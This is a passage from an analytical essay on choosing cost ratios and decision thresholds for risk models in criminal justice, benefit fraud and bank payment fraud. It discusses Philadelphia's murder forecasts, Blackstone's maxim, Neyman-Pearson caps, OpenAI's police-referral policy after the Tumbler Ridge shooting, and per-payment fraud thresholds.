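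In simple models, weighting errors during training can have a different effect from moving the threshold. A linear model separates guilty from innocent with a straight line (or a flat plane, with more variables), so it will misclassify some cases if the true boundary is curved. Moving the threshold shifts the line without changing its slope, whereas weighting can also change the slope so that the line fits best where the most heavily penalized errors occur. In an artificial example with two variables, Dmochowski and colleagues found that the best lines for the most extreme penalty ratios were at right angles to each other, while the threshold method's lines all had the same slope.

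They also tested a linear model on 1,000 loans from a German bank, weighting each loan by the money at stake. Average profit per applicant was 19.8 Deutsche Marks with weighting and 3.0 when they moved the decision threshold instead. The standard errors were about 15 and 18 marks, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, although weighting did better in a test that compared the methods applicant by applicant. Weighting helped little on the two smallest of their other data sets, which had 306 and 748 cases.

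When crimes are rare, putting a heavy weight on the few guilty cases also makes the model depend on those cases, including their coincidental details. If a police force has 40 known offenders among 50,000 people, weighting each offender by 1,000 adds no information about offenders, and the model may memorize the 40.

Decision trees split cases by one characteristic at a time. Elkan shows that changing the class balance, as weighting does, has little effect on how a tree grows but a large effect on pruning, the later step that removes branches with too little support. When guilt is rare, a standard pruning method often cuts the tree back to a single group, which it labels innocent. Either weighting the cases or leaving the tree unpruned can prevent this. Elkan recommends training on the data as given and using the costs to set the threshold.

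### When they mainly damage the scores

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) measured how far these techniques distort probabilities. The study used five public data sets, none about fraud, and two methods that combine many decision trees. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed rates was 5.2 percentage points without any adjustment, 5.8 with class weights, and 18.6 after deleting cases until the classes were equal. The usual measures of ranking hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the distortion.

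Class weights should multiply the odds, so their small effect is surprising. One likely reason is that Liu's random forests grew each tree until its final groups held only one kind of case. A group containing only fraud cases already has a predicted fraud rate of 100%, which extra weight cannot raise. The correction formula would push such a forest's scores too low.

On the most unbalanced data set, with 70 common cases for each rare one, deleting common cases raised the gap from 0.8 to 39.5 points. Liu attributes this mostly to the shortage of data, since only about 50 training cases remained and a comparison model trained on another 50 did just as badly. But the comparison sample was also balanced, so the test cannot separate the effect of having little data from the effect of balancing. Balancing alone would multiply the odds by 70, turning a true risk of 1.4% into a reported 50%.

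The correction formula also fails for SMOTE, a popular technique that creates artificial guilty cases by interpolating between real ones. On one type of model, the gap was 9.6 points with the formula and 9.0 without it. The formula corrects only for a change in how common guilty cases are, but SMOTE also changes what they look like. Fitting a new conversion from scores to outcomes on untouched cases reduced the gap to 2.6 points.

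### Results on fraud data

Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, compared weighted and unweighted training on two sets of card payments, always training on earlier transactions and testing on later ones. One set holds about 590,000 real online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Because fraud was rare in this set, the weighted training counted each fraud about 29 times as heavily as a legitimate payment. This lowered average precision (precision averaged over the whole ranking) from 0.548 to 0.513. If the bank reviewed the 1% of payments ranked most suspicious, it would catch 15.5% of the stolen money with weighting and 18.8% without it. A second software package gave nearly the same drop in average precision.

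Both measures depend only on the order of the payments, so the weights had made the ranking itself worse, and changing the threshold could not repair the loss. On the other data set, which is simulated, average precision barely changed, from 0.930 without weights to 0.931 with them. But legitimate payments' share of the money flagged in the top 1% fell from 53% to 42%.

In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) added threshold tuning and SMOTE to the comparison, using the card data with one fraud in 578 payments. The methods were scored on F1, which combines precision and the hit rate into one number. A plain random forest with a 50% cut-off scored highest, at 0.861. Tuning its threshold made no difference, and weights and SMOTE each lowered its score by about 0.02. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, improved from 0.721 to 0.767 when the cut-off was lowered to about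 12%.

Even a good random forest may need adjustment. Musayev ran the same tests on 45 other tasks, 30 of them artificial and the rest mostly involving handwritten digits, tumours and wines. Random forests gained the most from threshold tuning, about ten points on average. Across all the models, tuning alone added an average of 5.9 points, SMOTE with tuning added 7.6, and weights with tuning added 5.5, though the last average excludes neural networks.

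These experiments do not support routine weighting, so a plain model with a tuned threshold is the sensible starting point. They do not show which method gives the lowest total penalty for a particular ratio between the penalties for the two kinds of error, because neither F1 nor average precision includes such a ratio. Card payments also have better labels than most police or benefit records, since customers report many of the frauds that a bank misses.

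### How random forests take in costs

A random forest consists of hundreds of trees, each grown from its own random sample of past cases. Each tree casts one vote on how to classify a person. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes in detail the forest that Philadelphia's probation department used. The forest's 500 trees voted for high, moderate or low risk. The category with the most votes won, and ties went to the higher risk.

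The penalties are applied when each tree draws its sample. For an earlier Philadelphia forecast of murder and attempted murder, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, drew separate samples of people who were later charged and people who were not. Taking relatively more of the first group makes the crime more common in every tree's sample and so produces more votes for flagging. This is Elkan's resampling repeated hundreds of times. It wastes less data than deleting cases once, because each tree draws a different set of uncharged people.

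No exact formula links the sample sizes to the resulting ratio of errors, partly because the share of trees voting for a flag is not a calibrated probability, so Berk and colleagues found the sizes by trial and error. Department officials had said missing a future killer was about ten times as bad as wrongly flagging somebody, and the researchers adjusted the samples until the forest made roughly ten false positives for each false negative. Among 30,000 people, 322 of whom faced such charges within two years, the forest made 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives, a ratio of 9.5.

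But a ratio of error counts is different from a cost ratio. In the benefit example, the original threshold produces 12 false positives per false negative, yet it has the lowest total penalty of the four settings for any r from about 7 to 34. In Philadelphia, at r = 10, the forest's errors carry a total penalty of 1,764 + 10 × 185 = 3,614, in units of one wrongly flagged person. Flagging nobody would have carried a penalty of 10 × 322 = 3,220. On a separate test sample the figures are 4,173 and 3,450. By the officials' own ratio, the forecasts did more harm than making none. They do less harm only if a missed offender counts for at least 13 to 15 wrong flags. The "final cost ratio" of 2.6 that Barnes and Hyatt report for the later model is also a ratio of counts, 11,700 false positives to 4,468 false negatives.

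Berk and colleagues contrast their forest with an ordinary logistic regression, which flagged two people and caught one of the 322. They attribute its failure to the rarity of the crime and to relationships in the data that a linear method misses. But much of the failure may come from the 50% threshold, since hardly anyone's risk exceeds 50% when only about 1% of people face such a charge. A comparison at the forest's cost ratio would have needed a much lower threshold.

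### A cap instead of a price

All of these methods need a cost ratio. Neyman–Pearson classification instead caps the false positive rate at α and minimizes the false negative rate within that limit.

The obvious way to do this is to take some innocent past cases and set the threshold so that exactly a share α of them score above it. That isn't safe, as *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates by simulation. The sample is only a sample, and about half the time the true rate will be higher than the limit. The paper's "umbrella algorithm", which works with any scoring model, adds a margin. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, set out its steps. The developer sets aside n innocent cases that played no part in training, sorts them by score, and considers the k-th lowest score as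 a threshold. The chance that this threshold breaks the limit is at most

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The algorithm picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than a tolerance δ. With 1,000 honest claims and both α and δ at 5%, k is 962. Only 38 of the 1,000 may score above the threshold, rather than the 50 that a naive reading of 5% would allow. With fewer than 59 honest claims the algorithm cannot give the guarantee at all.

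A cap on the rate of false accusations suits a legal rule about what the state may do to innocent people, regardless of how many offenders it catches. Judges and legislators can set a cap without agreeing on how bad a missed crime is, and an auditor can test it using only innocent cases, which are plentiful. The College of Policing's limit of one false alert per thousand passers-by is a cap of this kind. A cap also keeps the false accusation rate within its limit when the proportion of guilty people changes. In a textbook case in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), the rule that maximizes accuracy wrongly flags 25.7% of the innocent once the guilty outnumber them two to one, while the capped rule stays at 5%. Assigning a penalty to each type of error makes more sense where the agency can weigh both on one scale, as when a tax office decides who should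 get a letter asking for receipts.

A drawback of capping the false positive rate is that the algorithm will use the full limit if doing so catches more fraud. If the benefit agency set the cap at 12%, the method would choose the lowest threshold in the earlier table, where catching each additional fraud means flagging about 34 more honest claimants. A fixed false positive rate also does not protect precision, which falls as fraud becomes rarer. A legislature that cares about both the false positive rate and precision could require a minimum precision alongside the cap, or it could compare the threshold set by the cap with the one set by the penalties assigned to each error and apply the stricter.

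The guarantee also depends on the cases labeled innocent being innocent. Uncaught fraudsters are recorded as honest claimants, often with high scores. If 10 of the 1,000 honest claims were undetected frauds and all scored above the threshold, they would take 10 of the 38 places allowed above it, and the agency would flag only 2.8% of the truly honest while missing more fraud than it had to. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a lower threshold, given an estimate of how many labels are wrong. It assumes that labeling errors are random within each class. If past investigators wrongly recorded honest people as fraudsters because they had high scores, those people are missing from the innocent sample, and the agency can exceed its cap even though the test shows compliance.

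## Who decides how many wrongly flagged people one missed crime is worth?

Someone has to choose the penalty ratio, r, before a threshold can be calculated from it. The best-known ratio in criminal law comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". The law professor John Kaplan, in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), showed how to convert such a preference into a standard of proof. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, r is 1/10 and a court should convict only when guilt is at least 90.9% likely.

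Designers of crime forecasts have often reversed the ratio, counting a missed offender as ten or even twenty times as bad as a wrongly flagged person. This puts the threshold for flagging someone at a 9.1% or 4.8% chance of offending. The reversal need not be inconsistent, because a conviction punishes someone for a past act, while a forecast may only determine how often they see a probation officer. A false positive in forecasting is someone who was predicted to offend but, as far as the authorities know, did not. Whether the reversal is reasonable depends largely on what happens to that person.

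### Murder forecasts in Philadelphia

In 2005, Philadelphia's probation and parole department, which was supervising about 50,000 people, asked the University of Pennsylvania to help it forecast murder. Most officers had 150 to 200 cases and saw each person about once a month. Berk and colleagues took more than 60,000 of the department's cases, trained a random forest on 30,000 of them and tested it on the rest.

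The 10:1 ratio came from several conversations with department officials. They considered missing a killer very serious but were not especially troubled by false positives. The main drawback they saw was the money spent on extra services, which might be worth providing anyway, since people flagged as likely killers are also likely to commit other serious crimes. They gave a number only when the researchers pressed them, and they did not object when the researchers tried ratios from 7:1 to 12:1. Berk and colleagues mention no discussion of the ratio with people on probation or with the public.

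| Charged with murder or attempted murder within two years? | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training sample: yes | 137 | 185 |
| Training sample: no | 1,764 | 27,914 |
| Test sample: yes | 147 | 198 |
| Test sample: no | 2,193 | 30,652 |

The forest identified about 43% of the people who later faced charges, and it flagged 13 to 15 others for each one it identified. Precision was 7.2% in the training sample and 6.3% in the test sample, roughly six to seven times the base rate of about 1 in 100, though Berk and colleagues describe the improvement as eightfold. Some of the people counted as false positives may have been killers, because fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders seemed to lead to an arrest.

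A flag made someone eligible for a special unit whose officers had fewer than 20 cases each. The officers met people often and could offer cognitive behavioural therapy and help with health, literacy and job skills. The department did not intend the forecasts to send anyone back to prison. On that description, a false positive wastes some money and gives a person more attention than they need, so a ratio well above 1 looks reasonable.

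But closer supervision can do harm, because officers who see someone every week have more chances to catch them breaking a rule, and even a missed appointment can lead to prison. Hyatt and Barnes later ran a randomized trial in Philadelphia, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision on the Recidivism of High-Risk Probationers* (2017). After a year they found no significant difference in new offending between intensive and ordinary supervision, but more of the people under intensive supervision had absconded, faced charges for breaking the rules or gone to jail. The trial did not test the murder unit, and murder is too rare for such a trial to measure an effect on it. Still, when the officials chose their ratio, they assumed that flagging someone would prevent some crime. If flagging prevents nothing, catching an offender is no better than missing one,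 and no threshold makes flagging worthwhile.

Philadelphia's judges then asked for the same forecasts to help them decide on bail. At the time, about 6,000 people were awaiting trial in jail and another 30,000 were awaiting trial out of jail. In bail decisions, a wrong flag could keep a defendant in jail. Probation officials had chosen the 10:1 ratio with counselling and frequent meetings in mind, so the judges would have needed their own ratio.

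*Algorithmic criminology* (2013) describes another model for people on probation or parole, with a ratio of 20:1. According to the paper, unnamed "stakeholders" chose the ratio, were satisfied with the results and adopted the model. It forecast whether someone would be the perpetrator or victim of a killing, an attempted killing or a non-fatal shooting. Perpetrators and victims were combined because their profiles were much the same. The model correctly flagged 153 people and wrongly flagged 987. A visit to warn someone that they may be shot is much less of an accusation than a visit to warn them against shooting somebody else, but the model could not distinguish likely victims from likely perpetrators.

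### When a flag can mean jail or prosecution

*Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence* (Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, 2016) covers over 28,000 cases in a large, unnamed American city. At an arraignment, held shortly after an arrest, a magistrate decides whether to release the suspect. The model predicted whether police would arrest the person for domestic violence again within two years, and if so, whether the new case would involve an injury. It was built to classify someone as a good risk only on very strong evidence, because many people involved think it far worse to release a violent offender than to detain someone harmless. The paper's summary doesn't give the number of wrongful detentions treated as equal to one wrongful release, or the number of people wrongly classified as bad risks.

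The paper reports that police re-arrested about 20% of the people released under existing practice, and that the figure might fall to 10% if magistrates released only those the model classified as good risks. Judging that result requires knowing how many people would be wrongly detained. Suppose magistrates release 1,000 people and police re-arrest 200 of them. If 30% of the people the model classifies as bad risks would be re-arrested, magistrates would have to detain 500 of the 1,000 to lower the rate among the rest to 10%, and 350 of those 500 would not have been re-arrested. If the share is 50%, magistrates would have to detain 250 people, 125 of whom would not have been re-arrested.

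Berk expected the total number in jail to fall, because magistrates would also stop detaining people who posed little risk. He told PhillyVoice, in *Computers could help stop domestic violence, Penn study finds* (2016), that the program would make "fewer mistakes of both kinds". That is possible, since a better model can reduce both errors, but magistrates would have to follow forecasts of low risk as readily as forecasts of high risk. No court had used the program yet, and the city had not decided what to do with people it flagged. Officials were considering programs to change offenders' behaviour as an alternative to jail.

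In England, Durham Constabulary used a random forest, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), on people in police custody. Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes describe it in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018). HART predicted whether a person would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), a lesser one (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Its designers penalised "dangerous errors", which underestimated a person's risk, more heavily than "cautious errors", which overestimated it. People at moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a scheme that let them avoid prosecution if they kept to a contract for several months. A cautious error that rated someone high-risk could deny them that chance and might leave them with a criminal record. Custody officers could depart from the forecast. The force has since dropped HART, reportedly in 2020 because of the work needed to keep it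 up to date and properly overseen.

Berk and his co-authors have used different ratios for other decisions. In *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014), they provisionally counted a false positive as twice as costly as a miss, which they thought broadly matched the preferences of the people involved. With that ratio, r is 1/2 and the threshold is 67%. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), officials responsible for arraignments provisionally chose 1:1. Ratios for forecasts in American criminal justice have therefore ranged at least from 1:2 to 20:1.

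Stakeholders usually agree quickly on how many false positives one false negative is worth, according to *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021). That agreement is less reassuring if most of them are officials who would be blamed for a missed crime. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) finds that most justice systems take no explicit position on which error is worse, and that studies validating their risk tools usually focus on the AUC. One such study, of a youth assessment in Hennepin County, Minnesota, does not mention false positives or false negatives.

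### Ten times as bad, or ten times as many?

Researchers can build even an agreed ratio into a model incorrectly, as they did in Philadelphia by matching the numbers of errors to the officials' 10:1 ratio. Other papers by Berk and his co-authors use the same test. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) defines the cost ratio as the number of one type of error divided by the number of the other.

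The medical statistician Paul Seed objected in a letter to the journal that had published the Philadelphia forecasts. In *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, Seed (2009) argued that the right decision has to be made for each person separately, by comparing their probability of offending with the 9.1% threshold. That rule doesn't determine how many errors of each kind will result. To see how far apart the two ratios can be, suppose a calibrated model sorts 1,000 people into three groups.

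| Risk | People | Will offend | Will not offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 588 |

At r = 10, an agency should flag everyone in the top two groups. This will produce 340 false positives and 12 misses, a ratio of about 28 to 1. An official who had asked for 10:1 might see that ratio and conclude that the model was flagging far too many people. The next table compares this policy with the alternatives.

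| Policy | False positives | Misses | False positives per miss | Total penalty at r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 72 | 0 | 720 |
| Flag the 30% group | 70 | 42 | 1.7 | 490 |
| Also flag 180 people from the 10% group | 232 | 24 | 9.7 | 472 |
| Flag both groups | 340 | 12 | 28 | 460 |
| Flag everybody | 928 | 0 | n/a | 928 |

To get close to ten false positives per miss, the agency would have to flag 180 of the 300 people in the middle group and clear the other 120, although all 300 have the same risk. This would also raise the total penalty.

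The ratio of false positives to misses also changes with the population, even if the officials' values stay the same. If the middle group's risk were 2% instead of 10%, the same threshold would flag only the top 100 people, producing 70 false positives and 18 misses, or about 4 to 1.

Blackstone's maxim has the same ambiguity, as Michael DeKay explained in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996). A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 90.9% will not necessarily acquit ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. If it applied that standard to the 1,000 people above, it would convict nobody, so 72 guilty people would go free and no innocent person would be convicted.

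Four published forecasts show that a matching count does not indicate whether the flags are worth acting on. Two are the murder models. The others are a forecast of repeat violence against intimate partners, from *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events* (2019), and a forecast of violence among white offenders, from *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020). Misses for the model that included victims come from *The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime* (Berk, 2009), which gives a total of 198 killings and shootings for what appears to be the same data. The last column is 1/(1 + r), the precision a model must exceed to do better than flagging nobody.

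| Forecast | Chosen ratio | False positives | Misses | False positives per miss | Precision | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder, Philadelphia (training sample) | 10:1 | 1,764 | 185 | 9.5 | 7% | 9.1% |
| Killings and shootings, including victims | 20:1 | 987 | 45 | 22 | 13% | 4.8% |
| Repeat intimate-partner violence | 10:1 | 763 | 77 | 9.9 | 8% | 9.1% |
| Violence, white offenders | 8:1 | 11,246 | 1,527 | 7.4 | about 15% | 11.1% |

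All four models come close to their target counts. But judged by the ratio chosen for each model, the partner-violence and Philadelphia murder forecasts do more harm than flagging nobody, while the other two do less. The partner-violence paper presents its 763 false positives as the result of a policy preference, but people who held that preference would have rejected the flags.

Seed suspected that a 10:1 ratio was too low for murder, and he did not recommend leaving everyone in Philadelphia unsupervised. At 100:1, the forecasts would reduce the total penalty by more than a third. He also described a false positive as holding someone in prison without need, but the department did not use its flags to keep people in prison. This misreading would affect anyone's choice of ratio, though not his arithmetic.

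### Putting a price on the harms

Officials pressed to say how many wrongly flagged people one missed crime is worth are mostly guessing. Economists have tried to estimate the cost of crimes directly, from victims' losses, spending on police and courts, and jury awards for pain and suffering. McCollister, French and Fang, in *The Cost of Crime to Society* (2010), put the cost at about $9 million for a murder, $107,000 for a serious assault and $42,000 for a robbery.

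The Philadelphia officials' ratio looks tiny by those figures, but r depends on how often the special unit prevents the murder. Suppose a year in the unit costs $5,000 per person (an invented figure) and has no other drawbacks. Then r would be about 1,800 if the unit always prevented the murder, about 17 if it prevented one in a hundred, and only 0.8 if it prevented one in a thousand. In the last case, the unit would avert an average of $9,000 of harm for each future killer flagged, or $4,000 after its own cost, which is less than the $5,000 wasted on each false positive. The dispute between 10:1 and 100:1 is therefore partly about how well the unit works, which nobody had measured when the officials chose their ratio.

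The harm of a false positive is harder to put a dollar value on, because much of it falls on the person flagged and never appears in an agency's budget. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2016), reporting on the domestic violence study, quoted a warning that even a few days of unnecessary jail can make someone lose their job. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang measured such effects in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2018). They compared similar defendants who were detained or released partly by luck, because some bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami are stricter than others. Release before trial lowered the chance of a conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer defendants pleaded guilty, and raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about 9 points. A cost matrix that includes only the daily price of a jail bed leaves out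 these effects on convictions and employment.

In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a particular crime, without assigning a dollar value to either. Respondents typically considered a day in jail about as bad as a burglary, and a month about as bad as a serious assault. By that measure, jailing someone for a month to prevent a serious assault does about as much harm as the assault, so it is justified only if the person would almost certainly commit it. Under the dollar figures that Babii and colleagues used for Broward County, the same detention is justified once the probability of an assault reaches about 8%. The thresholds differ almost entirely because the two methods value a month of freedom differently.

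Most people asked to make these hypothetical choices have never been in jail or suffered a serious assault, and may misjudge how bad each is. But the method has the advantage of asking them to imagine being wrongly flagged as well as being the victim of a missed crime, whereas officials who set a ratio seldom expect to be flagged.

In another survey, from 2022, researchers directly asked 575 Americans what ratio of false positives to misses a risk assessment should use, randomly varying the seriousness of the offence and the stage of the criminal process. Respondents preferred more false positives than misses, so they too reversed Blackstone, but they accepted fewer false positives than existing risk tools produce. Their answers depended on the seriousness of the offence and on how comfortable they were with numbers. The effect of comfort with numbers makes it harder to justify taking a ratio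 straight from an opinion poll, especially since specialists have confused how harmful errors are with how many there are.

### Can a wrongful accusation have a price?

All these methods weigh wrongful accusations against crimes on a single scale, which many people reject in principle. They hold that an innocent person has a right not to be punished or treated as a criminal, and that preventing other people's crimes does not justify violating it. A court may not jail a man it knows to be innocent, even if doing so would stop a riot in which several people would die. The state itself inflicts a wrongful punishment, whereas it only fails to prevent a crime. The innocent person who is harmed also usually gets none of the benefit.

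The usual reply to those who refuse to state a ratio is that every threshold implies one. A court that convicts only when it is at least 99% sure of guilt treats a wrongful conviction as 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, not infinitely worse. An authority can avoid wronging innocent people only if it never acts on uncertain evidence, which would mean abolishing criminal trials. On this argument, refusing to state a ratio leaves it to habit or to whoever configures the software.

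The reply is right about consistency, but it does not show that the trade-off is acceptable. Someone who drives to work accepts a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian without accepting that she may kill one whenever the benefits are large enough. Similarly, a legislature can accept that honest trials sometimes go wrong and still refuse to lower the standard of proof to catch more offenders. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin took a position between the two in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), arguing that people have no right to the most accurate procedure money could buy, but do have a right to one that gives proper and equal weight, for everyone, to the special injustice of punishing the innocent. A cost ratio could satisfy this condition, but not if it counted only staff time as the cost of a false positive.

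The objection is strongest when the flag itself leads to punishment or detention, and much weaker when it leads to an offer of job training. Berk and colleagues accept that many people would find their false positives far too numerous to justify any punishment or additional restraint. They defend the forecasts by pointing out that judges and parole boards already predict who is dangerous, often because the law requires it, and that nobody records how often those predictions are wrong. A published table of errors at least gives the public something to dispute. This is a good argument for replacing an official's hunch with a tested model, but not for flagging people nobody would otherwise have suspected.

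### Which mistakes make the news

Officials also have their own reasons to prefer one error to the other. Willie Horton, a convicted murderer in Massachusetts, failed to return from weekend leave from prison and later raped a woman. His case became an issue in the 1988 presidential election, and according to Berk and colleagues, American judges and parole boards have been extremely sensitive to such crimes ever since. Berk and colleagues also note that people judge Philadelphia's probation department largely by murders, which is one reason the department wanted to forecast them.

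False positives rarely attract that kind of attention. If a forecast keeps a man in jail, he commits no crime there whether the forecast was right or wrong, so other people can't tell which it was. Even he can't prove that he would have stayed out of trouble.

This can shift a threshold a long way. Suppose the public would choose r = 10 for the 1,000 people in the earlier example, but the official in charge fears headlines and so weighs a miss five times as heavily. She will act as if r were 50, which lowers her threshold to just under 2%, and she will flag all 1,000 people. Compared with the public's choice, she catches 12 more offenders and flags 588 more people who would have done nothing.

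Berk and colleagues hope that forecasts can reduce this pressure, since a judge who releases someone with a documented low risk has some protection if that person later commits a crime. But that protection depends on the model's ratio, and if the officials who fear the headlines also choose the ratio, their fear will influence every forecast.

Private companies face similar pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, as Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system had flagged the account, but human reviewers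 did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral to police.

O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, so that they no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would now refer the same account. She dated those changes to "several months ago", so the shift seems to have begun before the shooting. After meeting Canadian ministers, she promised to strengthen the criteria further and to review the automated systems' thresholds periodically. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, keeps the test of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" but includes the more flexible criteria.

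OpenAI had warned that referring users to police too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company. The political and legal consequences have come from the missed crime. By July, British Columbia was planning legal action over the failure to notify police, Strickland (2026) reported in *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

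OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI cited as a success the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of planning to kill his son. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag, and his lawyer denies his guilt. OpenAI has promised a safety report for early 2027 but has not said which figures it will include.

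## How do banks weigh a blocked customer against a stolen payment?

A bank can price a missed fraud more easily than a police force can price a missed murder, because the bank usually knows how much money was stolen. That amount varies from one payment to the next, so using a single cost ratio for all payments makes little sense. The harm to a customer when the bank blocks an honest payment is harder to price, and banks' formulas often leave it out.

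### A threshold for each payment

When a bank stops a suspicious payment, somebody has to look into it and contact the customer. Call the cost of that check C and the amount of the payment A. The bank pays C whether the flag is right or wrong. If it lets the payment through and has to bear any loss, its expected cost is p × A, where p is the probability of fraud. It therefore saves money by flagging when

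p ≥ C / A

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives this rule from Elkan's general formula. Its example is a €1,000 payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs €100 on average and checking it costs €10, so the bank should stop it. The threshold is a 1% chance of fraud for a €1,000 payment and 50% for a €20 payment, while a payment under €10 is never worth checking.

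The amount of a payment can understate the potential loss, though. In a public set of European card payments that Höppner and colleagues used, about a third of the frauds were for less than €1.10. Thieves often test a stolen card with a small purchase before making a large one, so A should include the later losses the bank could prevent by stopping the card.

Early results suggested that banks could save a lot by using costs that vary by payment. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and Ottersten, 2015) tested methods on 236,735 card payments from 2012 and 2013, 1.5% of them fraudulent. Total cost was the value of the missed frauds plus C for every flag, and savings were the percentage reduction in that cost compared with having no model. An ordinary random forest saved 33%. Using its probabilities with the cost-based rule raised that to 64%,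 and the best of the new methods, which also used the costs in training, saved 73%.

The standard measures of accuracy didn't always improve with savings. For a single decision tree, the cost-based rule raised savings from 32% to 60% but cut F1, which combines precision and hit rate, from 0.45 to 0.21. Höppner and colleagues also found, in 31,763 payments from a large bank, that the model with the highest savings had the worst F1. On the public card data, however, their cost-trained models did better than ordinary ones on both savings and the standard measures.

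A low F1 is no objection if a wrong flag really costs only a few euros of staff time, but that assumption can hide a large number of wrong flags. One of Correa Bahnsen and colleagues' random forests, trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, saved 57% with an F1 of just 0.036. Flagging every payment would have given an F1 of 0.029. Unless the forest caught very few of the frauds, which its savings make unlikely, about 98 of every 100 payments it flagged were legitimate. It still saved much more than the ordinary forest.

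### Counting the harm to an honest customer

Suppose a wrong flag also does harm h to the customer, who may be stranded at a petrol station or miss a rent payment. A wrong flag then costs C + h, a correct flag costs C and a missed fraud costs A. Putting these into the general formula gives

p ≥ (C + h) / (A + h)

If a check costs £5, the payment is £100 and the harm is £50, the threshold rises from 5% to about 37%. The cost ratio r falls from 19 to 1.7. The same £5 and £50 give these thresholds for other payments:

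| Payment | Threshold ignoring harm to the customer | Threshold with £50 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | 25% | 79% |
| £100 | 5% | 37% |
| £1,000 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| £10,000 | 0.05% | 0.55% |

Blocking a larger payment probably does more harm, since a £10,000 transfer may be a firm's payroll or part of a house purchase. If blocking it did £500 of harm, the threshold in the last row would be 4.8%, nearly a hundred times the bank's own figure.

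When the bank stops payments that fall between the two thresholds, it gains and its customers lose. Take 1,000 payments of £100, each with a 10% chance of fraud. Checking them costs the bank £5,000 and prevents £10,000 of fraud, so the bank comes out £5,000 ahead. But 900 honest customers suffer £50 of harm each, or £45,000 in all. The bank flags them even though its model and arithmetic are correct, because they alone bear those losses.

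Banks bear some of the harm from blocking a legitimate payment, since an annoyed customer may complain or leave. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from a French software company, assumes that each legitimate payment refused costs the card operator €10 for customer support and lost customers, plus the 2% commission it would have earned. Accepting a fraudulent payment costs the amount plus €20. With these illustrative figures, the operator should refuse the smallest payments when the probability of fraud exceeds about 33%, and the largest when it exceeds about 2%. The €10 covers only the company's loss, which may be far smaller than the harm to the customer. Höppner and colleagues mention that a bank could add a charge for the "friction" to cardholders, but they left it out of their calculations.

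The tutorial also estimates a smaller benefit from varying the threshold. On test data with 246 frauds, accepting every payment earned €216,525, and perfect foresight would have earned €251,032. A model with a 50% threshold captured 54% of that gap, and one with a single tuned threshold of 3% captured 63%. Letting the threshold vary with the amount captured 59%, or 64% after recalibration. With so few frauds, differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

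A bank can also choose a milder response than stopping the payment, such as showing a warning on the customer's screen. Suppose the warning costs the bank nothing, does £1 of harm to an honest customer and persuades one scam victim in five to stop. Assume also that a full check has the costs given earlier and always prevents the fraud. For a £100 payment, the bank should then do nothing below a 4.8% chance of fraud, show the warning between 4.8% and 42%, and hold the payment above 42%. Without the warning, it should hold payments from 37%.

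### Making banks pay for scams

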